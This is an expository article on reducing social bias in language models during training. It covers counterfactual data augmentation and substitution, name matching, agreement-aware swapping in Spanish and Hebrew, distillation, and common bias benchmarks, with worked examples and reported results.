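# Training-time debiasing of language models by data augmentation and distillation

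## Bias, counterfactuals and distillation: the background

Training-time debiasing means removing unwanted regularities from a language model while it is being trained. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a text. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, so it also learns the unwanted patterns in that writing. With data augmentation, engineers add, rewrite or reorder training texts until the unwanted pattern no longer holds in them. With distillation, they correct the outputs of an existing model (the teacher) and train a new model (the student) to reproduce the corrected outputs.

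### How a model picks up correlations

Most language models learn from one of two tasks. In next-word prediction, used to train GPT-2 and its successors, the model gets the beginning of a text and predicts the next word. In masked prediction, used to train BERT, it gets a sentence with a word blanked out and predicts the missing word from the words on both sides. In both tasks, the loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

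Suppose a corpus contains the phrase "the nurse said that" 100 times, with "she" as the next word 90 times and "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of $q$ and "he" the rest, its average loss over those places is

$$-0.9\log q-0.1\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.9$. The model ends up reproducing the counts. Even odds would cost it something: the average loss is about 0.33 at $q=0.9$ and 0.69 at $q=0.5$, so a model that somebody has pushed to even odds will drift back if it trains further on the same text. Add a copy of every sentence with the pronoun swapped, and the counts become 100 and 100. The minimum moves to 0.5 and the same training procedure now pulls the other way.

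Generating text can amplify bias in the training data. A model that always picks the most likely next word will write "she" after this phrase every time, even though "she" follows it only nine times in ten in the data. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists generation among the stages where a model's bias can exceed that of its training data.

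In real text the association is spread over thousands of contexts, but it can still be detected. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined GloVe, a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near). Flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, and European American names lay closer to them than African American names did. The vectors also held accurate information about the proportion of women in various jobs. The arithmetic does not distinguish between these results, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that an algorithm cannot identify prejudices by itself, because they differ from other regularities only in their harmful consequences. Someone therefore has to decide which regularities are unwanted before debiasing can start.

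### Social bias, selection bias and shortcuts

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats demographic groups where the group should not matter. Gallegos and colleagues define it more politically, tying the difference to historical and structural inequalities of power. They divide the harms into representational harms, such as a stereotype, a slur or worse performance on a dialect, and allocational harms, such as a résumé screener that rejects applicants from one group more often.

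Selection bias need not involve people at all. It is a preference for an answer because of its position or its label (A, B, C, D), not its content. If a model picks B, and picks B again after somebody has moved a different answer into that slot, the letter is doing some of the work. (Statisticians use the same phrase for unrepresentative sampling, which is another matter.)

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If most negative film reviews in a training set happen to be about sequels, a classifier can score well by looking for the word "sequel", but it will misclassify positive reviews of sequels.

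These categories overlap, but it is easier to say what the model should have done in some than in others. Reordering the options of an exam question does not change which answer is correct. Once someone has noticed a shortcut, there is usually a correct label to compare with the model's answer. Social bias is harder because it is unclear whether "nurse" should lead to "she" half the time or as often as nurses are in fact women. Gallegos and colleagues list both standards as fairness criteria. The first requires equal association with every group and the second requires agreement with a reference dataset, so no model can satisfy both when the dataset is lopsided.

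### Training, prompting and correcting the output

Developers can also reduce bias without retraining the model. They can add an instruction to the prompt telling the model to disregard gender, an approach that *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) examines. Or they can correct the output, by adjusting word probabilities during generation or rewriting the finished text. Gallegos and colleagues sort debiasing methods into four stages: pre-processing, in-training, intra-processing (changes to how the finished model generates) and post-processing. Their first stage includes both augmented training data and altered prompts because both change what goes into the model, but for cost, it matters more whether a method is applied during training or during use.

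A correction made during training takes up no room in the prompt and needs only one run per question. By contrast, an instruction takes up room in every prompt, and averaging the model's answers over every order of four options takes 24 runs per question. But retraining requires access to the training process and money for the run, and most people who use a commercial model through its interface have neither. Retraining also alters the model for every later question, including those where its answers correctly differed between groups.

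### Counterfactual fairness

Would the output have been the same if the person had belonged to another group? Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned that question into a definition. Let $A$ be the protected attribute (race, say), $X$ the other observed facts about a person, $U$ the background factors that nobody observes, and $\hat Y$ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$ and $a$, every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take,

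$$\Pr\big[\hat Y(a)=y\;\big|\;x,a\big]=\Pr\big[\hat Y(a')=y\;\big|\;x,a\big].$$

Here $\hat Y(a')$ is the prediction after setting $A$ to $a'$, holding the background factors $U$ fixed, and updating everything that depends on $A$. Both sides of the equation refer to the same individual, with $X=x$ and $A=a$. The equation means that the prediction for this individual has the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where the individual belonged to a different group. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations specifying which variables influence which. One infers the individual's probable background factors from the observed facts, replaces $a$ with $a'$, and recomputes everything that depends on $A$.

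In their best-known example, a car insurer sets its prices by car colour alone. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without using race. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, known as fairness through unawareness, therefore does not ensure counterfactual fairness. In the linear version of the example, including race in the regression does achieve it, because the regression can then discount the part of the colour preference associated with race.

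Nobody has a causal model of everything people write, so researchers on language models replace the intervention with an edit to the text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write two versions of a prompt as $x=T(C,a)$ and $x'=T(C,a')$, where $C$ is the task with its context, $a$ and $a'$ are the demographic expressions, and $T$ is a template that joins them. Two good answers can differ in wording, so they do not demand identical text. They require instead that

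$$Q_x(h)\approx Q_{x'}(h)\quad\text{for every }h,$$

where $Q_x(h)$ is the probability that the model's response to $x$ has the substance $h$, meaning its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. This property is counterfactual invariance.

Editing the race named in a prompt is a narrower test than the causal definition of fairness it stands in for. In the insurer's causal model, changing a driver's race also changes the probable colour of the car, whereas changing "a Black driver" to "a white driver" in a prompt leaves the car's colour as written. A model could therefore pass the textual test perfectly and still respond to neighbourhoods, schools or turns of phrase that correlate with race.

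### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Anyone who trains a model on edited text has to know whether the edit changes the correct label. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mother of two who works as a software engineer and becomes a father of two in the swapped copy. If the task is to name the person's occupation, the label stays the same, and training on both copies weakens any link between gender and the answer. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" changes the sentiment label from positive to negative, so training on both versions teaches the model to base its answer on the word that should determine it.

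Swapping a demographic word may or may not change the correct answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example "My mom gives birth to me", a true sentence that becomes nonsense when "dad" replaces "mom". They object that methods which treat groups as interchangeable push a model towards accepting both versions. Demir and colleagues therefore label each of their prompt pairs by whether the demographic difference should affect the answer, and train for invariance only where it should not. A program that only swaps words cannot make this distinction. Reordering multiple-choice options is a mixed case because the content of the correct answer stays the same but its letter changes, so the training label must change to match.

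### Distillation and soft targets

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one, or the averaged probabilities of several. For a language model the usual loss adds two terms at every position in the text:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_t\left[-\alpha\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+(1-\alpha)\sum_v P_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x_{<t})\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x_{<t})}{P_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

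Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next word in the data, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $P_\theta$ is the student's distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is the cross-entropy loss from the nurse example, which depends on the training text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when both assign every word the same probability.

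KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ over which distribution goes first. *KDExplainer* (2021) puts the teacher first, as above, so the divergence grows quickly if the student assigns very little probability to a word that is likely under the teacher. Gupta and colleagues put the student first and weight the two terms equally. In their version, the divergence is large when the student assigns a lot of probability to words that are very unlikely under the teacher.

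Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets and the single correct label a hard target. Soft targets carry more information because they also rank the wrong answers. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability of its being a carrot, and the ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things are similar. In the nurse example, one sentence from the corpus supplies a single pronoun, while a teacher trained on the corpus supplies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at that position, which summarize all 100 sentences.

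Very small probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues soften the targets further. They divide each raw score $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before converting the scores to probabilities, $q_i=\exp(z_i/\tau)/\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau)$. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had raised its score for "3" by a constant amount on all images. It had learned the digit from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

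That result means a student may pick up a teacher's associations from examples that do not display them. It also helps with debiasing, because an engineer who changes the teacher's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 corrects a lot of training signal at once, although the cross-entropy term still pulls the student towards the uncorrected text.

### Reward models and GRPO

Chatbots are usually trained further with reinforcement learning, which scores their responses rather than giving them target text to copy. The scores come from a reward model, a separate network fitted to human comparisons of answers. Most reward models are trained to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer to prompt $x$ that people preferred, $y^-$ is the one they rejected, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Group Relative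 Policy Optimization (GRPO) then samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the GRPO update. As Demir and colleagues point out, GRPO therefore never compares the answers to two versions of a prompt that differ only in somebody's race or gender.

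### How the common benchmarks work

Intrinsic measures of bias test a model's internal associations or word probabilities, while extrinsic measures test its behaviour on a task. Studies often use the same few benchmarks, and researchers dispute how much some of them reveal.

The oldest is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled on a psychological test that times how fast people pair concepts. It takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (male and female names, for instance), and two sets of attribute words (career and family). For each target word $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average cosine similarity to the first attribute set minus its average similarity to the second, cosine similarity being a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The score is an effect size,

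$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)},$$

where zero means no difference and 2 is the maximum. Flowers against insects came out at 1.50, and European American against African American names at 1.41. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the calculation to whole sentences built from bland templates such as "This is Katie." Their version is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

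Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, work with probabilities instead of vectors. Each of their 16,995 items pairs a context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation: "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score ($ss$) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The language modelling score ($lms$) is the percentage on which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. The combined score is

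$$icat=lms\cdot\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}.$$

A model with an $lms$ of 90 and an $ss$ of 60 gets a combined score of 72. The combined score includes the language modelling score because a model that chooses at random also has a perfect stereotype score of 50. Such a model gets a combined score of only 50.

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group. In one pair, for example, one sentence claims that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other claims the same of people who live in mansions. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, report the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score; the ideal is 50. To score a sentence, they mask the words it shares with the other sentence, one at a time, and add up the log-probabilities the model gives those words. They leave the group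 words out of the sum so that a sentence with "John" doesn't score higher than one with "Shaniqua" just because "John" is a more common name. BERT scored 60.5 in 2020, and the larger ALBERT scored 67.0. The test was designed for masked models, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes it as compatible with next-word models too.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is extrinsic. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote templates for 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each offering two people and some form of "unknown". In an ambiguous context, a girl and a boy stay after class to talk to their maths teacher, and the question is who is bad at math. The right answer is "unknown". A disambiguated context adds a sentence that settles the matter. Every question also comes in reverse (who is good at math?), so that a mere habit of naming the girl does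 not count as the stereotype. The bias score in disambiguated contexts is

$$s_{\text{DIS}}=2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{non-unknown}}}\right)-1,$$

where $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts the answers that fit the stereotype and $n_{\text{non-unknown}}$ counts all the answers that name a person. In ambiguous contexts they compute the same quantity and multiply it by one minus the accuracy, since a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions and answers "unknown" to 60, with the stereotype to 30 and against it to 10. The first quantity is 0.5 and the score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Some later work, such as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), uses accuracy in each kind of context.

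DiscrimEval, from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), tests whether a model's decisions about a person change with the person's demographics. Each prompt describes a person and a situation, such as a loan application, and the model has to answer yes or no. The researchers repeat each scenario with different demographic descriptions. A language model generated the test material, and people validated it. A model that approves otherwise identical applications more readily for one group does badly on this test, even if its output contains no stereotypes and is polite about the other group.

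## Swapping gendered words and names in training text

The simplest way to rebalance a corpus is to copy it, swap the gendered words in the copy, and train on both. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) defined this procedure in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* and called it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Their models were small by present standards and did one task each, but the swapping procedure is the same at any model size, and most later versions modify their method.

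### Matched pairs and the naive swap

Lu and colleagues start with measurement. Take the sentence "The doctor ran because he is late" and write a second version with "she". The two form a matched pair, which differs in gender and in nothing else, so any difference between the scores a model gives them is an effect of gender. For a set $D$ of matched pairs $(a,b)$ and a scoring function $s$, the bias is the average difference,

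$$B_s(D)=\mathbb E_{(a,b)\in D}\,[\,s(a)-s(b)\,].$$

They compute this separately for each occupation, using templates such as "The [occupation] cried because he was sad", and then average the absolute values over all occupations. Without the absolute values, a model that ties engineers to men and nurses to women equally strongly could score zero.

CDA turns the same pairs into training data. Let $x$ be a training text, $y$ its correct answer and $c$ an intervention, meaning a function that rewrites the text. The augmented dataset is

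$$D\cup\{(c(x),\,y):(x,y)\in D\}.$$

The naive intervention copies the training text and replaces every word on a two-way list of 124 pairs with its partner, such as "he" with "she", "king" with "queen", and "actress" with "actor". The copy keeps the original answer $y$, so using gender does not help a model predict $y$.

### Augmentation and substitution in numbers

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a doctor, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". The swapped copy has 20 with "he" and 80 with "she", so the combined corpus has 100 of each. The two counts come out equal whatever the starting ratio. As in the nurse example, the best prediction then gives "he" and "she" equal probability.

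*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposes counterfactual data substitution (CDS) to avoid the duplication. In a doubled corpus, almost every word count is even, hardly any word occurs exactly once, and there are fewer distinct words than in natural text of the same length. Under CDS, each document instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by its swapped version. The expected number of sentences with "he" is then $80\times\tfrac12+20\times\tfrac12=50$, out of an unchanged total of 100.

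That balance holds only on average. If each of the 100 sentences came from a different document, the count of "he" would have a standard deviation of 5, and any count from 40 to 60 would be unsurprising. But each coin flip applies to a whole document, so that nobody changes gender partway through a story. If the 100 sentences came from ten documents of ten sentences, each about a single doctor, the standard deviation would be about 16. This noise hardly matters for common words. But for an occupation that appears in only a few documents, substitution could leave the old skew in place or produce the opposite one, neither of which can happen with augmentation.

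Substitution takes less computation, though, because it leaves the corpus the same size, while augmentation with separate swaps for gender, race and religion would make it eight times as large. It is less clear that the unnatural word counts in augmented text do any harm. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) points out that Hall Maudslay and colleagues assumed this harm without demonstrating it. In Hall Maudslay and colleagues' own tests of gender association, substitution beat augmentation in 80% of the comparisons they counted, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

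### Where a word list fails

"Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", but a word list that gives "her" only one replacement produces either "His teacher was proud of his" or "Him teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues avoid this by using part-of-speech tags, which mark the first "her" as a possessive and the second as an object. The reverse swap has the same problem, since "his" can become "her" or "hers".

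Grammar tags don't help when a word has two meanings. Tokpo and Calders ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list over short professional biographies, and a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" came out as a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Elsewhere Laura, who had been teaching herself Python, became Anthony, who was "teaching herself some Python", because nobody had put "herself" and "himself" on the list. (Tokpo and Calders went on to train a neural rewriter that avoids many of these errors.)

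Some pairs may be counterproductive. Lu and colleagues pair "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that "manager" has become a neutral word, and that swapping it for "manageress" in texts about women preserves the idea that a plain manager is a man. Words such as "uterus" have no sensible partner, and a list of male and female pairs leaves out anyone who is neither.

Names are a bigger difficulty. A program that swaps titles and pronouns but leaves names alone will turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues' refined version, the grammatical intervention, therefore skips any gendered word that refers to the same person as a proper name. This keeps the text sensible but leaves some of the skew. If half of the 100 doctor sentences name the doctor, again with an 80 to 20 ratio of "he" to "she", augmentation turns the unnamed half into 50 sentences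 with "he" and 50 with "she". It only duplicates the named half, giving 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". The total is 130 against 70, so the share of "he" falls from 80% to 65% rather than to 50%.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the duplicates can strengthen a stereotype. The stereotyped gender's share rises only when the sentences without names mostly go against the stereotype. For example, if a word is stereotyped as male but those sentences mostly use "she", balancing them adds more "he" to the total, while the sentences with names stay as they were. For a word like "doctor", the duplicates are more likely to correct the bias partially.

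Lu and colleagues' experiment with a language model fits this account. They trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of next-word predictor, on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. About a fifth of its 36,718 sentences contain a gendered word. They compared the log-probability of each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". The average gap was 0.054 with the original text, 0.029 with the grammatical intervention and 0.008 with the naive one. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, barely changed, from 83.4 with the original text to 84.0 with the grammatical intervention and 83.6 with the naive one.

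The naive swap did better on both bias and perplexity, although Lu and colleagues attribute the small difference in perplexity to chance. The difference in bias is partly due to the test itself, because they also used the naive swap to construct the test pairs. A model trained on "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" equally often should do well on a test that compares those sentences. They also tracked bias during training and found that it grew as the loss fell, as expected if the model is learning how often gendered words appear with each occupation. With the naive swap, bias rose briefly and then returned almost to zero.

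### Coreference before and after

Much of the early evidence for CDA comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A system reads "The doctor ran because he is late" and has to link "he" to "the doctor". Lu and colleagues tested two neural systems trained on 2,408 documents from a standard benchmark. Their bias measure here was the difference between the linking scores for "he" and "she". In the first system the grammatical swap cut it from 3.00 to 1.03, and in the second from 2.95 to 0.93. Accuracy stayed where it was, going from 67.2 to 67.4 in the first system and from 69.1 to 69.0 in the second. (These figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's links that are right with the share of the true links that it finds.)

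A difference in internal scores may not change a system's decisions. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measures decisions about whom a pronoun refers to, using a test called WinoBias. The test has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, and US employment statistics determine which gender each occupation is stereotypically associated with. The harder sentences require knowledge of the world. In "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with the filing", an example that fits the test's template, "he" must be the lawyer. This sentence is stereotyped because most lawyers in the statistics are men. Replacing "he" with "she" makes it counter-stereotyped, but the pronoun still refers to the lawyer. In the easier sentences, syntax alone determines the answer. For example, if the lawyer called the assistant and asked her for the file, "her"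 can't be the lawyer. A system passes if it is equally accurate on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences of both kinds.

None of the three systems they tried passed, and the average gap was 21.1 F1 points. At about the same time, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used sentences that differ only in the pronoun and found gender bias in three publicly available systems. Their paper is also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*.

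Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to OntoNotes, the corpus used to train such systems. Over 80% of the people it refers to by a gendered pronoun are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title. Their remedy was a form of CDA, developed independently of Lu and colleagues. First they replaced every name with a code, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to his house". Then they asked crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the other gender, extracted swapping rules from the edits, applied the rules to the whole corpus and trained on the text both with and without the swaps. In some runs they also replaced the system's word vectors with ones debiased by a 2016 method from Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes a gender component.

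The table gives the neural system's F1 scores on the development set, the part of the data researchers use while building a method.

| Training set-up | Harder, stereotyped | Harder, counter-stereotyped | Gap | Gap on easier sentences | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names coded, new vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names coded, text swapped | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
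| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

Coding the names on its own left a gap of more than 20 points on the harder sentences, so most of the reduction in the third row came from the swap. But a significant gap remained until the researchers also changed the vectors. On the separate test set, the full treatment cut the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1 on the harder sentences and from 11.3 to 0.4 on the easier ones, and it lowered the OntoNotes score by 0.7 points.

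On the harder test sentences, the average score across the two conditions was 61.3 both before and after CDA, so the system did not get better overall at working out whom a pronoun referred to. Its score fell by 12.5 points where the stereotype pointed to the right answer and rose by 12.6 where it pointed to the wrong one. This is a success for fairness, but it also suggests that some of the original 74.9 on stereotyped sentences came from guessing by gender, and that CDA removed this guessing without giving the system another way to find the answer.

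WinoBias is deliberately difficult. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Ordinary text usually has enough other clues to identify the person, and the system seems to rely on gender when those clues are missing.

### Matching names

Tokpo and Calders mention a practical drawback of coding names as E1 and E2. Real text contains names, so the text a model processes in use will contain correlations that were missing from its training data. Hall Maudslay and colleagues keep the names and swap them too, so "he" can become "she" in a sentence about Tom without a mismatch between name and pronoun.

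Each name needs a partner to swap with. They take the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and describe each one by how many boys and how many girls received it. These two counts capture both how common a name is and how strongly it is tied to one gender. If a program matched names on frequency alone, it might pair John, which is nearly always male, with Taylor, which may be either. Every male Taylor would then become John, and the swap would not change the gender. If it matched on gender alone, it might pair the very common James with the rare Sybil. "Sybil" would then appear mostly in texts originally about men and would become a new marker for masculine contexts.

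The name-swapping technique represents each name as a point on a plane and pairs male and female names one-to-one in the way that minimizes the total distance within pairs. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, finds this matching. The pairs stay the same throughout the corpus. Names such as Rose and Mark are also ordinary words, so a separate program first checks whether each occurrence is a name.

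They trained word vectors on Gigaword, a large newswire collection, and on Wikipedia, and measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), where zero means no difference. On Gigaword, the association of men with mathematics and women with art scored 1.32 without treatment. The naive swap lowered it to 0.67, while the grammatical swap, which skips named people, lowered it only to 1.16. Name matching brought it to −0.49 with augmentation and −0.19 with substitution, neither distinguishable from zero. This ordering would be expected if names carry much of the bias.

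The same association was harder to remove from Wikipedia, where name matching with substitution reduced it only from 1.64 to 1.05. On Gigaword, the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family also remained clearly positive, falling from 1.74 to 1.45, although one might have expected name matching to help most on this test. This may be because matching evens out the contexts of a name and its own partner, whereas the test compares names like John and Paul with names like Amy and Joan, which need not be partners.

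Name matching also did better in a later experiment with actual decisions. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers to predict occupations from biographies, on data they had deliberately skewed by gender. The difference between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions was 0.105 with the original text, 0.065 with swapped words and 0.045 with swapped words and names. In detecting toxic online comments, the difference fell from 0.94 with the original text to 0.047 with swapped words and 0.021 with swapped words and names. The list with names was the one that produced "Spinster of Accountancy", so the method evidently works on a classifier even when some of the sentences are clumsy.

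### The bias that simple tests miss

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that making "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he" may only hide the bias. They examined two methods that alter word vectors directly. Both define a word's gender bias as its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and both reduce that projection sharply. But the words keep their positions relative to one another. When "nurse" moves away from "she", "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" move with it and stay close to it.

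They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard algorithm (k-means) to sort the treated vectors for these words into two clusters, without giving it gender labels. If the bias were gone, the clusters would match the words' original gender bias about half the time. The clusters matched for 92.5% of the words after one method and 85.6% after the other, compared with 99.9% and 100% before treatment.

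Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender of another 4,000. It was right for 88.9% of them after the first method and 96.5% after the second. When they ran the WEAT with first names instead of words like "he" and "girl", the old associations with family, art and science reappeared. They worry less about analogies with "he" and "she" than about problems such as a hiring program that learns to favor some implicitly masculine words and then favors others too.

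They had not tested CDA, so it was unclear whether changing the text would work better than changing the vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran the clustering test on both approaches, scoring how closely the clusters followed gender on a scale from 0 to 1. Name matching and substitution scored 0.420 on Gigaword, 58% lower than without treatment, and 0.609 on Wikipedia, 39% lower. CDA without names did significantly worse. Giving the vector-editing method the same 5,000 names improved it by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia, so the longer word list cannot fully explain how well name matching and substitution did.

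But their classifier still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the biased words on Wikipedia, even after the best treatment. It is hard to say how worrying this is, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that some of these associations are legitimate. For example, "engineer" and "car" both lean male, but they would be related even in a world without stereotypes. A perfect score on the clustering test might require separating words that are related for good reasons. The test can detect surviving bias, but it can't determine how much clustering would be right.

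### Changing one noun and everything that agrees with it

Swapping gendered words is easy in English because few English words change with gender. In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* for a man and *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* for a woman. Four of the six words change. A program that swaps only the noun writes *El ingeniera alemán*, which is ungrammatical. In Hebrew, verbs change with gender too.

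In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) split the conversion into four steps because they had no paired sentences to learn it from.

1. Analyse the sentence. A parser works out which word depends on which (*experto*, for example, describes *ingeniero*) and gives each word its dictionary form, its part of speech and a tag such as "masculine singular".
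2. Change the tag of one noun that refers to a person, here *ingeniero*, from masculine to feminine.
3. Infer which other tags have to change to agree with it.
4. Generate the new forms. A separate model takes *experto* and the tag "feminine singular" and produces *experta*.

The third step is the new part. The parse is a tree of links $i\to j$, each joining a word $i$ to the word $j$ on which it depends. The model gives every possible sequence of tags $t_1,\dots,t_n$ a score,

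$$S(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i\to j}\big[\log k_i(t_i)+\log g_{ij}(t_i,t_j)\big],$$

and the probability of the sequence is proportional to $e^{S}$.

The factor $g_{ij}$ measures how well two linked tags go together, given the two parts of speech and the grammatical relation between the words. The model learns it from parsed sentences, and it is high for an adjective and its noun when their genders match. The factor $k_i$ equals a constant $\alpha$ greater than 1 if word $i$ keeps its original tag and 1 otherwise, which discourages needless changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set $\log\alpha=1$, so $\alpha$ is about 2.7. An adjective linked only to the altered noun therefore switches to feminine if $g_{ij}$ is more than 2.7 times as high when the genders match as when they differ. Since the links form a tree, an algorithm can find the most probable set of tags exactly, without trying every combination.

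Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences for comparison. Excluding the noun that the experimenters had changed, the simpler of two versions of the model produced the right form for 89.5% of the words in Spanish and 86.8% in Hebrew. These figures somewhat overstate its ability, because most words don't need to change. In Spanish, it found 74% of the tags that needed to change, and 93% of the changes it made were correct. Hand-written agreement rules made correct changes 97% of the time but found only 51% of the tags that needed to change.

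It often missed words joined by "and". In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns describe one man, but nouns joined by "and" don't normally have to share a gender, and the model cannot detect that these two refer to the same person. *Alemán* causes a different problem because it can mean a German man or the German language.

To see what all this does to a language model, Zmigrod and colleagues took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages and trained on the original text, on the text with naive swaps added, and on the text with their own rewrites added. They then compared the log-probabilities of short phrases. These are some of the results for "the good engineer" in Spanish, where a number closer to zero means a more probable phrase:

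| Phrase | Original text | Naive swap | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* (male) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* (female) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

With the original text, the male phrase leads the female one by 3.7. The naive swap leaves that lead roughly unchanged and makes the ungrammatical phrase more probable than either correct one, as expected, since the augmented corpus contains many such phrases. Rewriting with agreement cuts the lead to 2.0 and makes the ungrammatical phrase less probable than before.

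The rewrites reduced stereotyping in all four languages, by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Naive swapping also reduced it in some of the languages. The rewrites compared well with naive swapping on grammaticality in every language except Hebrew, where the conversion also made more mistakes. The test covers only four adjectives ("good", "bad", "smart" and "beautiful"), so it provides little evidence about stereotypes in longer text.

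Bias is also difficult to measure in these languages. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) applied substitution to BERT and measured its associations between gendered words and professions in English and German. They concluded that their measure suited English but not German, where the name of a profession usually has a grammatical gender. In German, an association between *she* and the feminine word for "teacher" reflects grammar rather than bias.

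### Translating the swap into other languages

Zmigrod and colleagues' method needs a parser, a large set of annotated sentences and an inflection model for every language. Later multilingual studies used methods that require fewer resources.

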